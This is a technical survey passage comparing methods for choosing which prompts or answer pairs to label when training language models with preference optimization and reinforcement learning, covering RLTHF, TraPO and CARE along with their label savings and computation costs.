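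A random audit of 30 unanimous questions has a 96% chance of finding at least one error, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many there are. Three errors in 30 would give an estimated rate of 10%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 27%, or roughly 13 to 160 errors among the 600 questions. If the audit found none, the true rate could still be about 9%.

The audit measures these errors better than it corrects them. GRPO makes no update when all eight rollouts are wrong, so even with the gold answer, the trainer would have to sample more rollouts until one is right, fine-tune the model on a written solution, or use a calibration reward to lower the model's confidence. Yang, Fu and colleagues list independent audits among the ways people can still guide training when they no longer grade each answer.

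### Choosing answer pairs for preference labels

A preference label records which of two answers is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) drew answers to each prompt from a pool of 30 open models. A set of small reward networks scored the answers, and the spread of their scores measured uncertainty. The study compared rules for choosing one pair of answers per prompt and used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

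| Pair chosen for labelling | Gain on four benchmarks, in points | Gain on a reward-model benchmark, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Answers from a large and a small Qwen model, with no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs gave worse results than choosing at random for DPO. For reward models, it was no better than random, within the margin of error. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a useful pair needs a clear difference in quality, because comparing two similarly good answers gives a noisier signal. When they used rules to find pairs with large gaps in quality, 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs gave better DPO results than 60,000 random ones.

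The method in the last row of the table uses no labels at all. It assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model's answer is better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. It did slightly better under DPO but worked badly for reward models and for two alternatives to DPO, so labels were still useful there.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an active selection rule that first picks the prompts where the model's responses have the lowest average log-probability, then the response pairs with the largest estimated difference in quality. The rule had no consistent advantage over random selection with the same number of labels. In one test of harmlessness, a GPT-5 judge preferred the trained model to its starting version 85% of the time after random selection and 66% after active selection. Active selection prevented some runs of one small model from collapsing, but each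 cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random selection.

The two studies may disagree about large gaps because their answers came from different sources. One used answers from thirty models of different sizes, so some were very good and some very bad, while Oh and colleagues sampled every answer from the model they were training. Neither study tested semantic entropy. *ActiveDPO* (2025) instead estimates uncertainty about a preference from the gradients of the model being trained.

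### Dividing labels between people and AI judges

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI model to label everything, then sends people the labels most likely to be wrong.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers.
2. The trainer fits a reward model to those labels. For each pair, it subtracts the score of the rejected answer from the score of the preferred one.
3. A small or negative difference means that the reward model does not support the label. People relabel a batch of these pairs, and the program reverses the most strongly contradicted labels without asking anyone.
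4. The trainer fits a new reward model to the human labels, typically repeated four times each, and to the AI labels with large differences. The cycle then repeats.

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, human labels on 6% of the data raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, human labels on 7% of the data raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each human label added 15.9 times as much accuracy as a label on a random pair on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. After DPO on HH-RLHF, the model beat its starting version 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.5% when humans labelled random pairs and 55.7% when they labelled every pair.

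The choice of pairs explains only part of this advantage. The full method also repeats the human labels and leaves out doubtful AI labels. In a test on HH-RLHF that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, it reached 87.7% after five rounds. Without those two steps, it reached 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels (75.7%). The random baseline appears to have used neither step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing pairs.

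Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a reward model on all the existing human labels, reversed the 20 to 25% that it contradicted, and treated the result as the truth instead of hiring annotators. Those labels are probably easier for another reward model to learn than fresh human judgements, so 6 to 7% may be too few in practice.

A router can also send only the hard cases to an AI judge that needs more computation. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model whose uncertainty grows as a pair of answers becomes less like its training data. Pairs whose uncertainty is above a threshold go to a judge that reasons before deciding. This was more accurate than sending the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The method saves computation rather than human labels. The router ignores uncertainty that comes from evenly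 matched answers, because a better judge may not help with those.

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure of distance to look for errors that disagreement misses. The model answers each question eight times, and the most and least common answers form a preference pair. Each round allows 300 labels. Some go to questions with little agreement among the answers, and the rest go to questions with high agreement whose internal representations are furthest from those of questions already checked and found correct.

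In the fourth round with Llama-3-8B, 83 to 87% of the high-agreement questions chosen by distance had wrong labels. Choosing the questions with the least agreement from the same subset gave 70 to 74%, and choosing at random gave much lower rates. This is promising, but the best threshold for "high agreement" was only four or five matching answers out of eight, so the result may not hold for unanimous answers. Estimating how common these errors are also requires a random sample, not a targeted search.

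After four rounds and 1,200 labels, CoAct reached 43.6% on GSM8K, compared with 34.6% for random selection. Most of that gain came from the model's own labels and from new questions it generated. When trained only on the labels it had requested, CoAct reached 36.4%, about the same as selection by entropy (36.6%). On MATH, this labels-only version scored 12.0%, compared with 12.1% for random selection.

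### Mixing gold answers with majority votes

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, some prompts have gold answers and the rest use a reward such as a majority vote. Xu, Parmar and colleagues derive a bound on the benefit of mixing. If N_o labels are correct and N_a automatic labels are wrong at random with probability ε, the shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks by a factor of at least

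√(1 + N_a(1 − 2ε)²/N_o)

In the budget example, buying labels for the 100 most uncertain questions leaves 900 votes, 160 of them wrong. The formula then gives a factor of 2.2, but it assumes that errors are random, and a model's repeated mistakes aren't random.

Simply mixing unlabelled prompts with labelled ones helps little. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that adding 3,000 unlabelled prompts to 1,000 labelled ones this way raised average accuracy by only 0.6 points. The paper's own method, also called TraPO, raised it by 3.2 points, to 42.6%. The best method without labels reached 38.3% with 45,000 prompts, about a point less than training on the 1,000 labelled prompts alone. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled prompts, TraPO beat training on 45,000 labelled prompts, with about 91% fewer labels.

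TraPO records how the pass rate on each labelled prompt changes during training. For unlabelled prompts, it records the share of rollouts that match the majority answer instead. It then keeps the unlabelled prompts whose curves have the highest cosine similarity to the average labelled curve. This check does not exclude confident errors. If the average labelled pass rate rises from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5, a wrong answer whose share rises identically has a similarity of 1, and a wrong answer that is unanimous throughout has a similarity of 0.98. TraPO does not choose which prompts to label, so its results do not show whether uncertainty is a good way to choose them.

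*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses labelled prompts to learn how the internal features of correct and incorrect rollouts differ. It also reports better results with 10% of the labels than with all of them. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) replaces the vote with scores from an AI judge and reports gains of 5 to 10 points on several reasoning tasks. *DE-Venus* (2026) selects prompts and constructs rewards for the unlabelled ones as stages of a single pipeline.

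Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, directly tested using uncertainty to choose which prompts to label. They trained four models on the *DAPO* questions with eight rollouts per question, using gold answers for 20% of prompts and majority votes for the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. CARE is their method.

| Model | Votes only | 20% labelled at random | 20% labelled by answer entropy | CARE, 20% labelled | All labelled |
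|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi4-mini-instruct | 26.3 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Selecting by entropy beat random selection on only one of the four models, and neither did much better than using no labels. Wrong votes on the other 80% of prompts still made training collapse. Both methods did better when the trainer discarded the votes and used only the labelled prompts.

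Wang, Lu and colleagues measure the value of a label by how much it would change the advantages. If A is the vector of advantages from the gold answer and Ã the vector from the vote, the value is the length of A − Ã. For eight rollouts:

| Group | Entropy | Value of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Eight identical wrong answers | 0 | 0 |
| Five identical wrong answers, three right | 0.66 | 5.66 |
| Three identical wrong answers, five other wrong answers | 1.67 | 2.83 |

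The second group is the most valuable to label because the gold answer reverses every advantage. Ranking by entropy places the third group higher, but none of that group's rollouts are right, so the gold answer can only cancel a bad update. This may be why selecting prompts by entropy worked poorly.

CARE can't compute the value of a human label before getting it, so it trains two small classifiers that use the model's internal activations, the lengths of its responses and the sizes of the answer clusters. The first estimates whether the vote is right, and CARE keeps the 10 or 25% of votes it rates most reliable. The second estimates the value of labelling each remaining prompt, and CARE requests labels for the prompts with the highest estimates and drops the rest.

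Dropping unreliable votes seems to matter at least as much as choosing the right prompts to label. On every model, CARE did better than a method that used the gold answers to find the most valuable prompts but kept the votes on all the others.

### What the labels are, and what selection costs

| Method | Type of label | Labels saved at equal quality | Who labelled in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
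| ActiveUltraFeedback | Preference | 83–92%, compared with random pairs | An AI judge |
| Active selection tested by Oh and colleagues | Preference | None shown | AI judges |
| RLTHF | Preference | 93–94%, compared with labelling everything | People, from existing data with some labels reversed |
| CoAct | Preference | Not measured | GPT-5 with reference answers |
| TraPO | Final answer | About 91%, compared with labelling everything | Existing gold answers |
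| CARE | Final answer | At most 60%, on the smallest model | Existing gold answers |

CARE may need labels for a larger share of the prompts than its budget suggests. The budget limits the share of prompts labelled in each batch, but training went through the data twice. If the second pass chose entirely different prompts from the first, a 20% budget would require labels for 40% of the prompts. On the smallest model, CARE needed a 40% budget to match full labelling, which could mean labelling as many as 80% of the prompts.

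None of these methods reduces the amount of step-by-step grading, where the reduction could be largest. Lightman and colleagues collected 67 step labels per problem for 12,000 problems, so leaving out 90% of the problems would avoid about 720,000 step labels, compared with 10,800 final answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues cite work by Duan and colleagues that applies active learning to models that grade steps.

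These savings require extra computation for selection. In the budget example, the model must generate 8,000 answers to choose 100 questions, and clustering them takes between 7,000 and 15,400 comparisons. GRPO samples the rollouts anyway, and training with CARE or entropy selection took about 8% longer than with random selection. ActiveUltraFeedback needs up to 30 answers for every pair it labels, which is worthwhile only if labels cost much more than computation.

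Waiting for human labels could make training much longer. CARE requests about 13 labels for each batch of 64 prompts and can't update the model until it has them. With gold answers already on file, its two passes through the data, or about 540 batches, took about 22 hours. If annotators took an hour over each batch, the same run would last more than three weeks.
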